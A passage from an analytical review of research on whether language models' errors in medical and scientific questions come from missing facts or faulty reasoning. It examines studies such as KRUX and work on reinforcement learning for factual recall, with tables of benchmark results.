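The increase in accuracy didn't require many new facts. Before fine-tuning, Jiang and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question and recorded how often the model chose each option. After fine-tuning, the model's most common answer changed from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. In most of the 159, the correct option had already been the second most common answer. Making a close second the most common answer can raise accuracy while the written facts get worse, which is more evidence against a near-perfect link between the two.

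Some researchers look for errors inside the model instead of in its text. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a GPT model label factual errors step by step and then had reviewers check claims against references. They found that when a model writes a false step, its internal representation changes more erratically from layer to layer. A small classifier trained on this pattern gave a false step a higher error score than a true one about 74% of the time for a Qwen model and 75% for a Llama model. Scores based on the uncertainty of the models' word choices did worse, at 63% and 54% respectively.

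The classifier learned from the labels, so it may also have learned the labelling model's mistakes. An erratic representation could come from a fact the model never stored or from one it stored but has difficulty retrieving.

### Sorting the questions

Comparing whole answers avoids the need to judge individual steps. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* does this with 15 models on three datasets, prompting each model for a quick answer and then a slower, reasoned one. The method treats the quick answer as retrieved knowledge and attributes any change to reasoning. By this measure, reasoning helps in mathematics, physics and chemistry but can hurt in fields that depend more on knowledge. However, Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning also helps models recall single facts, so some of what this method counts as reasoning may be recall.

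Thapa and colleagues label the questions themselves as knowledge-heavy or reasoning-heavy. A knowledge-heavy question can be answered by recalling a single fact, for example which element causes blind staggers in livestock. A reasoning-heavy question requires several steps or combines several findings. One such question describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a plowing tractor, with small pupils and wheezing in both lungs, and asks for the best treatment.

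MedXpertQA already had such labels. The researchers used them to train a classifier based on PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text. On 100 held-out questions, the classifier agreed with the original labels 81% of the time, and medically trained annotators did so 79% of the time. On 100 questions from other benchmarks, the classifier agreed with the medical experts 85% of the time.

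The labels are about as reliable as people can make them, but two annotators still disagreed on 18% of the questions. Reasoning-heavy questions also tend to be longer, and a simple model that uses only the word count labels 72% of all questions correctly. One of the classifier's mistakes was on a long case about a woman with thirst, high blood sugar and a page of test results. The classifier labelled it reasoning-heavy, but an expert labelled it knowledge-heavy because the final question asks only which test screens for kidney damage.

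Thapa and colleagues applied the classifier to 12,609 questions from 11 benchmarks and found that 32.8% were reasoning-heavy. The share ranged from 3.8% in GPQA's medical questions to 97.7% in MedBullets, a set of clinical cases. It was 8.5% in MedMCQA and 65.4% in MedQA. MedMCQA supplied a third of the questions, which lowered the overall share. If each benchmark counted equally, the share would be about 41%. A question counted as reasoning-heavy only if the classifier was at least 75% confident, so a lower threshold would have raised the share.

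MedMCQA supplied most of the initial question pool for *m1*, and a high score on it mainly shows that a model can recall facts.

### Scores on the two kinds of question

Every model that Thapa and colleagues tested scored higher on knowledge-heavy questions, which ask directly for a fact, than on reasoning-heavy ones. The 8B version of HuatuoGPT-o1, for example, scored 56.9% on knowledge-heavy questions and 44.8% on reasoning-heavy ones. These results count against the view that medical models mainly lack facts, because if they did, the knowledge-heavy questions should be among the hardest.

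The gap between knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy scores means much less once the benchmarks are separated. MedXpertQA, on which most models do badly, supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions but only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones. A model could score lower on reasoning-heavy questions just because more of them come from a hard test. The last column below corrects for this by recalculating the knowledge-heavy score as if its questions came from the 11 benchmarks in the same proportions as the reasoning-heavy ones.

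| Model | Knowledge-heavy (%) | Reasoning-heavy (%) | Knowledge-heavy, same mix of benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 8B | 56.9 | 44.8 | 43.4 |
| m1, 7B | 58.5 | 45.5 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| o4-mini | 77.0 | 68.9 | 69.3 |

The correction shrinks gaps of 8 to 13 points to about 2 at most, and reverses HuatuoGPT-o1's. MedBullets has only seven knowledge-heavy questions in each of its two versions, so its part of the correction is unreliable, but no gap is much more than 2 points when it is left out. On MedQA alone, which has hundreds of questions of each kind, HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 71.1% on one kind and 71.2% on the other. DeepSeek-R1 had a modest gap on MedQA, scoring 93.2% on knowledge-heavy questions and 88.7% on reasoning-heavy ones.

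BioASQ, which asks biomedical questions without offering answer options, is an exception. HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 57.5% on its knowledge-heavy questions but 29.2% on its reasoning-heavy ones. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 72.8% and 45.4%. These gaps are within a single benchmark, so the mix of benchmarks can't explain them. That makes them better evidence than the overall scores against the view that the errors come from missing facts. However, the reasoning-heavy group is small, and GPT-4o graded the answers, which may be less reliable when the answers are more complicated.

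Missing facts could also produce such a gap without any faulty reasoning, because a question with several steps usually needs several facts. Suppose a model knows each relevant fact 80% of the time and reasons perfectly. It will get 80% of the one-fact questions right, but only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the questions that need three independent facts. To treat the mechanic, a model must know that these symptoms suggest pesticide poisoning and that atropine and pralidoxime treat it. A wrong answer could come from lacking either fact.

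An earlier version of the study, *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025), presents reasoning as the more fundamental problem, on the grounds that a system can look up a fact but not how to weigh conflicting symptoms. That is a reason to care more about reasoning errors, but it doesn't show that they are more common.

### A misleading start

Thapa and colleagues also ran a test in which missing facts can't explain the result. They wrote the first sentence of the model's answer and had the model continue from there. The sentence proposed a wrong option and expressed some doubt, such as "Perhaps A is correct, but I should examine this more carefully before deciding." They averaged the scores over three wordings.

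| Model | Normal accuracy (%) | After a misleading start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.4 | 29.3 |
| MedReason, 8B | 50.4 | 24.4 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 8B, fine-tuning only | 51.9 | 32.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1, 8B, with reinforcement learning | 52.9 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.7 | 68.0 |
| o4-mini | 74.4 | 74.3 |

MedReason is a medical model fine-tuned on reasoning that GPT-4o wrote with the help of a structured database of medical facts. Adding one sentence of doubt to the prompt halved its score. Its weights were the same with and without that sentence, so it had not lost any facts. In 86% of its failures, it adopted the suggested answer.

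Thapa and colleagues conclude that a misleading start reduces accuracy more on reasoning-heavy questions than on knowledge-heavy ones, and in relative terms it usually does. MedReason lost 59% of its correct answers on reasoning-heavy questions and 49% on knowledge-heavy ones. In percentage points, however, its accuracy fell slightly more on the knowledge-heavy questions (26.8, against 24.4). The misleading start made MedReason miss facts it could otherwise recall about as often as conclusions it could otherwise reach.

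Misleading openings hurt HuatuoGPT-o1 far less after reinforcement learning than before it, which suggests that this training helps a model reconsider a bad start. Thapa and colleagues also found a simpler remedy. When they added misleading openings to a quarter of a Llama model's fine-tuning examples, its relative loss fell from 19.3% to 4.9%. The weakness is probably a habit of following the text so far, since it shrank so easily. The test doesn't measure how often a model goes wrong this way without being given a wrong answer.

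### Training on one kind of question

If the two kinds of question test different abilities, training should also affect performance on them differently. Thapa and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on m23k, a set of about 23,000 examples made for *m1*, and then training it further on 7,627 questions that two small models usually got wrong. One version used reasoning-heavy questions, another used knowledge-heavy ones, and a third used a random selection of equally hard questions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for the fine-tuning examples, and the reinforcement learning used GRPO.

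| Training | Knowledge-heavy (%) | Reasoning-heavy (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason step by step | 56.9 | 40.7 | 51.6 |
| m23k, answers only | 52.5 | 38.3 | 47.8 |
| m23k, with reasoning | 60.5 | 47.1 | 56.1 |
| m23k, then fine-tuning on knowledge-heavy questions | 60.1 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| m23k, then fine-tuning on random hard questions | 60.0 | 47.9 | 56.0 |
| m23k, then fine-tuning on reasoning-heavy questions | 60.5 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
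| m23k, then reinforcement learning on reasoning-heavy questions | 63.6 | 49.0 | 58.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only, on m23k and reasoning-heavy questions | 59.5 | 43.6 | 54.3 |

Fine-tuning on 7,627 hard knowledge-heavy questions did not improve the model's score on knowledge-heavy questions. Any new facts it learned were mostly not the ones tested, as you would expect if medical facts are numerous and largely separate. Fine-tuning on the reasoning-heavy examples raised the score on reasoning-heavy questions by 2 points, as you would expect if reasoning is a skill that carries over from one case to another.

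More surprisingly, reinforcement learning on only reasoning-heavy questions raised the model's score by 3.1 points on knowledge-heavy questions and 1.9 on reasoning-heavy ones. Because GRPO supplies so little outside information, the gain probably came from better use of facts the model had already stored, or from better elimination of wrong options. Like Wu and colleagues, Thapa and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning prunes false and irrelevant claims.

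The gain on knowledge-heavy questions was at least as large on benchmarks that contributed no training questions, where the score rose from 49.6% to 53.3%. This makes it less likely that the model had just become familiar with a particular exam.

Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning gave the lowest overall score of any version trained with reasoning. The fine-tuning may have supplied facts, but the reasoning in its examples seems to have mattered more than the answers, because training on the same m23k questions with answers only left the model worse than the untrained version prompted to think step by step. As with *m1* itself, the experiment can't separate the effect of the facts in R1's reasoning from the effect of showing the model how to use them.

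The same training produced a different pattern on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on reasoning-heavy questions raised its overall score from 51.1% to 53.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 54.1%, so the two methods worked about equally well. Its score on knowledge-heavy questions rose by 1.7 points after fine-tuning on knowledge-heavy examples and by 2.1 after fine-tuning on reasoning-heavy ones. Thapa and colleagues don't report a matching reinforcement learning run on knowledge-heavy questions for either model, so we can't tell from their results whether practice at reasoning caused Llama's gain or whether practice at recalling facts would have done as well.

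## What changes when the facts are supplied

Researchers can also put the relevant facts in the prompt, so that every model has the same knowledge, and see which errors remain. Suppose the bladder question came with two statements, that cisplatin can damage hearing and that it works by cross-linking DNA. A model that still answered "free radicals" would probably have reasoned badly, while one that switched to the right answer would originally have lacked one of those facts or failed to use it.

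Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on science questions in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They call the method KRUX and the supplied facts "knowledge ingredients". The version they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning adds new checks but still tests only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### How KRUX works

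A source model answers a question and writes out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 rewrites each fact in that reasoning as a general sentence that makes sense on its own. The researchers then put these sentences and the question in the prompt for the model they want to test.

In their conference slides, Li and colleagues use a question about why an AC motor needs a variable voltage when its supply frequency varies. The correct answer is to avoid saturation, and the other options include extending the motor's life and making it more efficient. One knowledge ingredient from R1's reasoning is that induction motors work best at a constant ratio of voltage to frequency. It doesn't mention saturation, so the tested model still has to work out what goes wrong when the ratio changes.

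The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three fine-tuned versions of each. Li and colleagues distilled these versions from R1, using about 462,000 mathematics examples, about 512,000 science and technology examples, or both sets. None of the six fine-tuned versions went through reinforcement learning in this study. Because the order of the facts might affect the answers, the researchers shuffled the list and repeated each test five times.

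### Three results

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, when the prompt contains facts from the model's own reasoning and when it contains facts from R1's. The MMLU-Pro and LabBench scores come from reduced versions of those benchmarks.

| Model | GPQA, own facts | GPQA, R1's facts | MMLU-Pro, own facts | MMLU-Pro, R1's facts | LabBench, own facts | LabBench, R1's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
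| Plain Qwen | 34.24 | 47.19 | 59.03 | 68.86 | 30.93 | 41.40 |
| Qwen, science | 41.63 | 52.50 | 64.71 | 69.69 | 31.75 | 43.79 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 39.47 | 53.53 | 66.93 | 74.00 | 30.18 | 41.17 |
| Qwen, both | 40.81 | 54.46 | 65.71 | 71.64 | 33.83 | 43.90 |
| Plain Llama | 29.06 | 43.57 | 47.73 | 60.53 | 34.40 | 42.27 |
| Llama, science | 38.95 | 53.17 | 59.14 | 68.19 | 36.04 | 46.87 |
| Llama, mathematics | 36.16 | 53.75 | 59.65 | 69.01 | 34.78 | 45.55 |
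| Llama, both | 39.43 | 54.73 | 63.81 | 72.74 | 36.61 | 48.65 |

Plain Qwen scores 35.27% on GPQA without added facts. Adding facts from R1 raises its score to 47.19%, above the 41.63% that the best reasoning-tuned Qwen scores without them. A list of facts can therefore improve a small model's GPQA score more than a large amount of reasoning training.

Li and colleagues say R1's facts improve the plain models by at least 20% and put them at least 10% ahead of the reasoning-tuned ones. These figures match the results only as relative gains. On GPQA, plain Qwen with R1's facts gains 11.92 percentage points, or 34% of its original score, and leads the best reasoning-tuned Qwen by 5.56 points, or 13%. In one case, on MMLU-Pro, plain Llama with R1's facts trails the Llama trained on both sets, 60.53% to 63.81%.

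R1's facts also help the reasoning-tuned models. With them, the Qwen trained on both sets goes from 40.81% to 54.46% on GPQA. (The exact starting point is unclear because the paper prints the same scores for the reasoning-tuned models with their own facts as with no facts, but a separate table gives this model a similar 40.63% with no facts.) When both have R1's facts, this model beats plain Qwen by 7 points, so the training must have improved something that the facts don't provide. Li and colleagues report that reasoning-tuned models consistently do better than plain ones given the same facts, but on LabBench the Qwen trained on mathematics scores slightly below plain Qwen.

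For the third result, Li and colleagues gave the plain models facts taken from the reasoning of the mathematics-trained ones. On MMLU-Pro, plain Qwen scored 63.66% with these facts and 59.03% with its own. They report significant gains for both Qwen and Llama on both GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

Mathematics training might have taught the models these facts. To check, Li and colleagues had a language model turn each fact into a multiple-choice question. One question was about the cause of hyperfine structure in a type of spectroscopy. Plain Qwen correctly answered 72.30% of the questions based on GPQA facts, and the mathematics-trained version answered 73.02%. On the MMLU-Pro facts, they scored 82.49% and 81.50%. The researchers conclude that the training mostly helped the model recall relevant facts it already had.

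This is decent evidence that mathematics training added few facts, but it doesn't show that plain Qwen had stored them all. Each question has five to seven options, so after allowing for lucky guesses, plain Qwen had probably stored about two-thirds of the GPQA facts. Recognising a fact among options is also easier than producing it unprompted.

### Whether the lists give away the answers

If a knowledge ingredient contains the answer, a model can improve without using any knowledge. Li and colleagues inspected the facts extracted from 300 pieces of reasoning and report that none revealed the final answer.

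One of their examples suggests that the check was too lenient. A GPQA question describes a gene therapy that makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene, and asks which of four structures isn't involved. The facts from plain Qwen's reasoning include the statement that the process "does not involve R-loops", one of the four options. R1's list includes a statement that R-loops are separate from normal splicing and another that the polyA tail, also one of the options, is unrelated to exon skipping. A model could narrow the four options to two by matching words.

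The researchers also gave each plain model the facts extracted from its own reasoning. If R1 had added information during extraction, scores should have risen. They barely changed, with Qwen going from 35.27% to 34.24% on GPQA and Llama from 28.13% to 29.06%. But this check can't detect whether the lists include answers that were already in the reasoning. Plain Qwen's score would stay the same if the list contained its own answers, but would rise if the list contained R1's answers, because R1 is a much stronger model.

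The size of the gain also depends on which model extracts the facts. On GPQA, facts from R1's reasoning led to scores 13.0 points higher than facts from plain Qwen's when R1 did the extraction, 11.7 points higher when Gemini 3 Flash did, and 8.5 points higher when a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did. The gain appears with all three extractors, so it isn't specific to R1's summaries.

For the 2026 version, Li and colleagues added a test that mixed each question's facts with facts from five other questions in the same subject. The average gain on MMLU-Pro across the eight models fell from about 8.5 points to 5.6. They argue that if the lists were mostly hints about one question, the extra facts should have removed much more of the gain. I think this reads the result too generously, because a sentence that gives away the answer still does so among facts about other questions.

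### Mathematics training on science questions

The KRUX scores come close to the experiment suggested earlier. If the models lack facts, mathematics training should raise their scores much more when the prompt supplies those facts. These are the score differences between the mathematics-trained and plain models, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Qwen, own facts | Qwen, R1's facts | Llama, own facts | Llama, R1's facts |
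|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 5.2 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.9 | 5.1 | 11.9 | 8.5 |
| LabBench | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 3.3 |

The gain from mathematics training is somewhat larger with R1's facts on GPQA, but smaller on MMLU-Pro. The training seems to help on these two benchmarks whether or not the model has the facts. It does little for Qwen on LabBench either way, as you would expect if reading protocols and DNA sequences takes a different skill. The LabBench scores are noisy, though, because one of the three tasks has only 33 questions but counts for a third of the score.

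Much of the benefit may come from better calculation. Li and colleagues also built SciReas, a collection of 15,567 questions from ten existing benchmarks, covering subjects from physics to medicine. They kept only topics that require both specialist knowledge and multi-step reasoning. Training on mathematics alone raised Qwen's SciReas score from 37.07% to 41.99%, while training on science alone raised it to 40.47%.

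The researchers then selected a harder set, SciReas-Pro, of 1,260 questions that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at low reasoning effort and right at high effort. A model has the same weights at both settings, so they took these to be failures of reasoning. They examined a sample of 80 and attributed 90% of the failures to reasoning. But Gekhman and colleagues found that a model can also recall more when it reasons for longer, so the models may have got some of these questions right at high effort because they recalled a fact they had missed at low effort.

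Only 88 of the 1,260 questions contain no numbers. The table shows how many of those each model got right.

| Training | Qwen, correct out of 88 | Llama, correct out of 88 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 12 |
| Mathematics | 12 | 12 |
| Science | 21 | 14 |
| Both | 25 | 21 |

Mathematics training barely helped on questions without numbers, but on questions with numbers it raised Qwen from 14.25% to 17.58% and Llama from 11.52% to 17.24%. This fits poorly with the third KRUX result, because if mathematics training generally made scientific facts easier to recall, it should have helped on both kinds of question.

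With only 88 questions, a real gain of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The split is also crude, because any standalone number puts a question in the mathematical group. The bladder question would count as mathematical because it mentions a hearing loss of 45 decibels.

### New facts, reminders and hints

A list of relevant facts also indicates how to approach a problem. One of the paper's examples involves doubling a quantity and converting cups to gallons. The facts R1 listed for it are that doubling means multiplying by two, that a gallon is 16 cups, and that converting to a larger unit requires division. A 7B model can surely double a number without help, but together the three facts amount to instructions for solving the problem.

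Li and colleagues acknowledge that R1's facts might be new to the model, or that the model might already know them and benefit because the list narrows the search. Their multiple-choice check doesn't show which is true, because it covers facts from the mathematics-trained models and not R1's.

Plain Qwen's gain of 11.92 points on GPQA is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on how much it would improve if it had learned the facts on R1's lists. Some of the questions it gained need a fact that Qwen never learned, and the rest need only a reminder or a hint. The limit doesn't cover every missing fact, because R1 may have left out a fact that a question requires. R1 may also have written something false, since the researchers checked the lists against its reasoning but not whether that reasoning was true.

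True but irrelevant facts would make a useful control. The researchers could give the model a list of the same length and style, drawn entirely from other questions, and introduce it in the same way. Any gain would come from the longer prompt or the suggestion that the facts might help. The mixed lists don't provide this control because they still include the relevant facts.

*Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) retried failed questions with a randomly chosen piece of knowledge, knowledge the model had already used correctly, or knowledge it had misused or left out. When the model's only fault was leaving knowledge out, supplying it raised accuracy significantly.

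Testing with a random fact still can't show whether the relevant fact was new to the model or reminded it of something it already knew. To find out, the researchers would also have to ask the model about each relevant fact beforehand and sort the questions by whether it knew the answer.

| Facts in the prompt | What could produce a gain |
|---|---|
| True facts from another subject | A longer prompt, or the suggestion that facts might help |
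| True but irrelevant facts from the same subject | The above, plus a reminder of the subject |
| Relevant facts the model can already produce when asked | The above, plus hints about which facts matter |
| Relevant facts the model can't produce when asked | The above, plus access to facts it lacked or couldn't recall |

If the gain in the third row were nearly as large as the gain in the fourth, most of the KRUX gain would come from hints. The researchers would need the completion test from Calderon and colleagues to divide the fourth row into facts the model never learned and facts it couldn't recall.

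### The errors that remain

Even with R1's facts, the best of these small models gets about 45% of GPQA questions wrong. Li and colleagues attribute these errors to limits on reasoning. That is probably true of some of them, but others may occur because small models don't always use the information in the prompt.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on questions paired with a passage containing the answer. In 61% of the 7B model's failures, its output had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and in another 24% it declined to answer or hedged. These aren't reasoning errors in any useful sense. The KRUX models clearly used many of the facts they were given, since their scores rose so much, but they may have ignored others.

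*ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark that includes images, gives better evidence of errors that facts can't fix. The researchers read two models' reasoning and sorted the errors into misread structures, missing knowledge and faulty attribution. In faulty attribution, the model identifies the structure correctly and has the relevant chemical knowledge, but picks the wrong feature as the main cause of an effect. The researchers then gave the models descriptions of the structures, chemical facts verified by experts, or both.

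Supplying the right information corrected many of the misreadings and knowledge gaps but did little for attribution errors. Given both kinds of information, the models corrected 19% and 16% of these errors, but rerunning the original prompt corrected 14% and 12%, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Attribution requires choosing the main cause from several plausible ones, which is the sort of judgement the third view refers to.

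Supplying facts still seems to help larger models a great deal on questions that mostly require retrieval. *ListQA* (2026) compares closed-book answers to requests for lists of facts with answers written with the source Wikipedia page in the prompt. The page improved every model's answers greatly, and far more than thinking did. With the page, the strongest models did almost as well on complex lists as on simple ones, while smaller models still had trouble putting the facts together.

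*ListQA* concludes that reasoning can't substitute for missing knowledge. But its test gives models more help than KRUX does, because the page they receive contains the answers. The facts also come from Wikipedia, and frontier models have already stored most of them, so much of what the page supplied to those models may have been facts they had learned but couldn't recall.

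## Whether reinforcement learning adds facts or only makes them easier to recall

A fact in the prompt helps a model only while it is there. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so it could in principle add facts the model lacked. But in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model trains on its own answers. If it never writes "cisplatin" when asked which drug damaged a patient's hearing, training has no correct answer to reinforce.

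### When every answer is wrong

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*. The chance that a group of *G* rollouts contains at least one correct answer is

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

If the probability *p* of a correct answer is 0.5%, a group of eight rollouts has about a 4% chance of containing at least one. In the other 96% of groups, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The last column below shows the chance of at least one correct answer in 40 rollouts, assuming that training on other questions doesn't change *p*.

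| Probability of a correct answer | At least one correct in 8 rollouts | At least one correct in 40 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 18% |
| 2% | 15% | 55% |
| 10% | 57% | 99% |

Questions that a model always gets right are equally useless, because every answer earns the same reward. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that the model's success rate must be between about 18% and 82% for at least 80% of groups to contain both right and wrong answers.

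*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three other algorithms that, like GRPO, get no signal from a question when none of its rollouts is correct. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), GRPO's predecessor, can still make an update in this case because it doesn't use the group's average. That update makes the sampled wrong answers less likely but doesn't indicate which other answer is right.

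Developers can get around the problem by giving partial credit. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a question-answering system whose exact-match reward produced no signal with groups of four, so the researchers switched to a score based on shared words. *From Storage to Access* (2026), which trains models to draw out stored knowledge, combines exact-match and shared-word scores. If the right answer is "Bobby Paterson", "Bobby Gillespie" would earn half the shared-word credit. But many facts have no such halfway answer; "paclitaxel" and "cisplatin", for example, share no words.

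*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the beginning of a reference solution and lets it finish. This produces more correct rollouts, but it also supplies outside information, so the model could learn facts from the solution itself.

### How much a reward can teach

A model can learn the answer to a training question by guessing. If it picks at random from the four options of the bladder question, at least one of eight rollouts will be right 90% of the time. The reward then makes that option more likely, and after enough repetitions the model will reliably choose cross-linking of DNA. It has learned something new about this question, but it may still fail to give cisplatin's mechanism when asked without the options.

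Guessing is much slower when there are many possible answers. If a model knows nothing about a stranger's birthday, each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Information theory measures how much a right-or-wrong score is expected to reveal, in bits:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For the birthday, this is about 0.03 bits per guess. Showing the model the date supplies all 8.5 bits at once. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, makes the same comparison for memorising one of *N* values. A model shown the value needs a fixed number of examples, while a model told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number that grows with *N*. The post reports that 60 small training runs fit this prediction.

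The score carries at most one bit per rollout. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue that all the useful information in this kind of training comes from the rewards, because the model wrote everything else itself. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the one-bit limit to DeepSeek-R1-Zero and gets at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, for all of its reinforcement learning. By comparison, the model was pretrained on trillions of tokens.

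Learning new facts through reinforcement learning is difficult because a reward carries close to a full bit of information only when the model is right about half the time. The model is almost always wrong about facts it doesn't know, so each reward provides very little information. The total number of bits isn't the obstacle, since even 5.3 million bits could encode many birthdays.

Improving a model's mathematics seems to take far less information than teaching it facts. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They report that its score on school mathematics rose from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same number of parameters reached 83%. Another table in the paper lists the untrained model's score as 88.2%, which would make the gain much smaller. Twenty-six bytes is barely enough to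 store the name of one drug and one side effect, so the model must have been able to do most of the mathematics already.

### Training on factual questions

If reinforcement learning mainly changes how a model uses what it has already learned, it might also improve recall of stored facts. Yang and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Reasoning*. They asked three models for a single short answer, with no chain of thought, and trained them with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama, OLMo and Qwen, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked the answers.

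The researchers removed any test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. They searched for pairs of similar questions, then used a language model to check whether both questions in a pair depended on the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions. Any improvement on the remaining questions must come from something other than memorising answers during the training.

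They compared reinforcement learning with three other methods, using the same questions. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on the correct answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it to prefer each correct answer to the wrong answer it gave most often. Rejection fine-tuning repeatedly sampled the model's answers and trained it on the correct ones. The table shows accuracy in percent.

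| Training | Natural Questions: Llama | OLMo | Qwen | SimpleQA: Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.15 | 22.79 | 21.42 | 5.43 | 3.56 | 4.15 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.45 | 25.39 | 23.67 | 5.43 | 3.88 | 3.97 |
| DPO | 30.48 | 23.06 | 22.94 | 5.11 | 3.88 | 4.15 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 36.70 | 25.33 | 27.03 | 5.52 | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.39 | 36.91 | 34.12 | 4.74 | 4.33 | 3.88 |

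Reinforcement learning raised scores on Natural Questions by 13 to 16 points, far more than any other method. The average relative gain was about 27% across the three models and four tests (Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and SimpleQA). SimpleQA scores barely changed, and the average without them was about 36%.

Reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning depends on the test. On PopQA, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score from 16.96% to 22.27%, but fine-tuning on the answers raised it to 22.07%. For the other two models, fine-tuning achieved about three-quarters of the gain from reinforcement learning.

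Larger models also improved, with the 72B Qwen rising from 34.64% to 49.61% on Natural Questions. After training, the 7B model scored almost the same as the 72B model had before training, which is hard to explain if scores on this test depend mainly on how many facts a model has stored. Using PPO instead of GRPO gave similar results.

Some of the gain may come from answers becoming easier for the judge to accept. Yang and colleagues had people mark 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge accepted 45 of the earlier answers and 59 of the later ones, a rise of 14. The human markers accepted 56 and 64, a rise of 8. The judge never accepted an answer that the people rejected, which is good evidence that the models weren't learning to get wrong answers accepted. But it wrongly rejected 11 answers before training and 5 afterwards. With samples this small, the difference could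 be due to chance, but the true improvement in recall may be noticeably smaller than the rise in the judge's scores.

Training could also teach a model a dataset's conventions for answers. If someone asks when a film came out, the answer might be a year or a full date, and it might refer to the premiere or the general release. Practice on Natural Questions would help a model make these choices on new questions without improving its memory. But training on one set of questions also improved scores on the others, except SimpleQA, so the models can't have learned only the conventions of a single dataset.

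### Which facts became easier to recall

Yang and colleagues next looked at the test questions for which each model's most likely answer was wrong before training. They sampled 128 more answers to each question from the untrained model, counted how many were right, and checked whether the trained model answered correctly.

| Correct answers in 128 samples before training | Share answered correctly after training |
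|---|---|
| 0 | 6–13% |
| 9–16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The gains from training therefore came mostly from answers that the model already gave some of the time. Some facts in the top row, which the model never produced in 128 samples, may also have been stored but very hard to recall. A model that gives the right answer with probability *p* misses it in all 128 samples with probability (1 − *p*)¹²⁸, which equals 5% when *p* is about 2.3%. With no correct answers in 128 samples, the 95% upper bound on *p* is therefore about 2.3%, not zero.

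Others may have been lucky guesses, or right answers that the judge had rejected because of their wording. In the human check, 11 of the 55 answers that the judge marked wrong before training were right. A model that knows a fact can still have a count of zero if it usually words the answer in a way the judge rejects.

The pass@k results also suggest that training mostly raised the probability of answers the models could already give. On Natural Questions, the trained models did as well with one or two attempts as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32, but the gap between them narrowed greatly by 256 attempts. By contrast, when Gekhman and colleagues turned reasoning on, its advantage over direct answers often grew with more attempts. Reasoning may therefore help a model recall facts that it almost never gives when answering directly.

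A narrow gap at 256 attempts doesn't prove that the untrained model had stored the facts. If a question asks for a year and the model picks at random among 50 plausible ones, it has a 99.4% chance of hitting the right year at least once in 256 attempts. Yang and colleagues' results are good evidence that training rarely produces answers the model couldn't produce before, but weaker evidence that the model had stored all those answers.

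### Learning from the hardest questions

Yang and colleagues tested whether most of the benefit comes from training questions that the model sometimes gets right. They grouped questions by how often the untrained model answered them correctly in 128 samples, then trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

| Training questions | Share of the full gain achieved |
|---|---|
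| Never right in 128 samples | 83% |
| Right in 3 to 64 | 70% |
| Right in 65 or more | 31% |

The hardest questions made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from using everything. The gains from training on each of the three groups separately add up to 184% of the full gain, so what the model learns from them must overlap, and the 83% can't be read as the hardest questions' contribution to the full run. Training on the hardest and middle groups together produced the full gain.

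Repeated sampling helps explain how a model can learn from questions it seemed unable to answer. Yang and colleagues made eight passes through the data and sampled five answers to each question on each pass, for 40 in total. If the model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, there is a 33% chance that at least one of those 40 answers is right. GRPO gives a rare success extra weight, and the reward makes the model more likely to give that answer on the next pass.

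The reward on these questions started very low and rose steadily, but some of that progress could come from memorised guesses. More importantly, the model also improved on facts kept out of training, which guessing the training answers can't explain. It must have learned something more general, such as giving more weight to a less obvious answer when the first one that comes up is merely common. Some of the improvement could also come from learning which form of answer the judge accepts.

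### Why SimpleQA hardly changed

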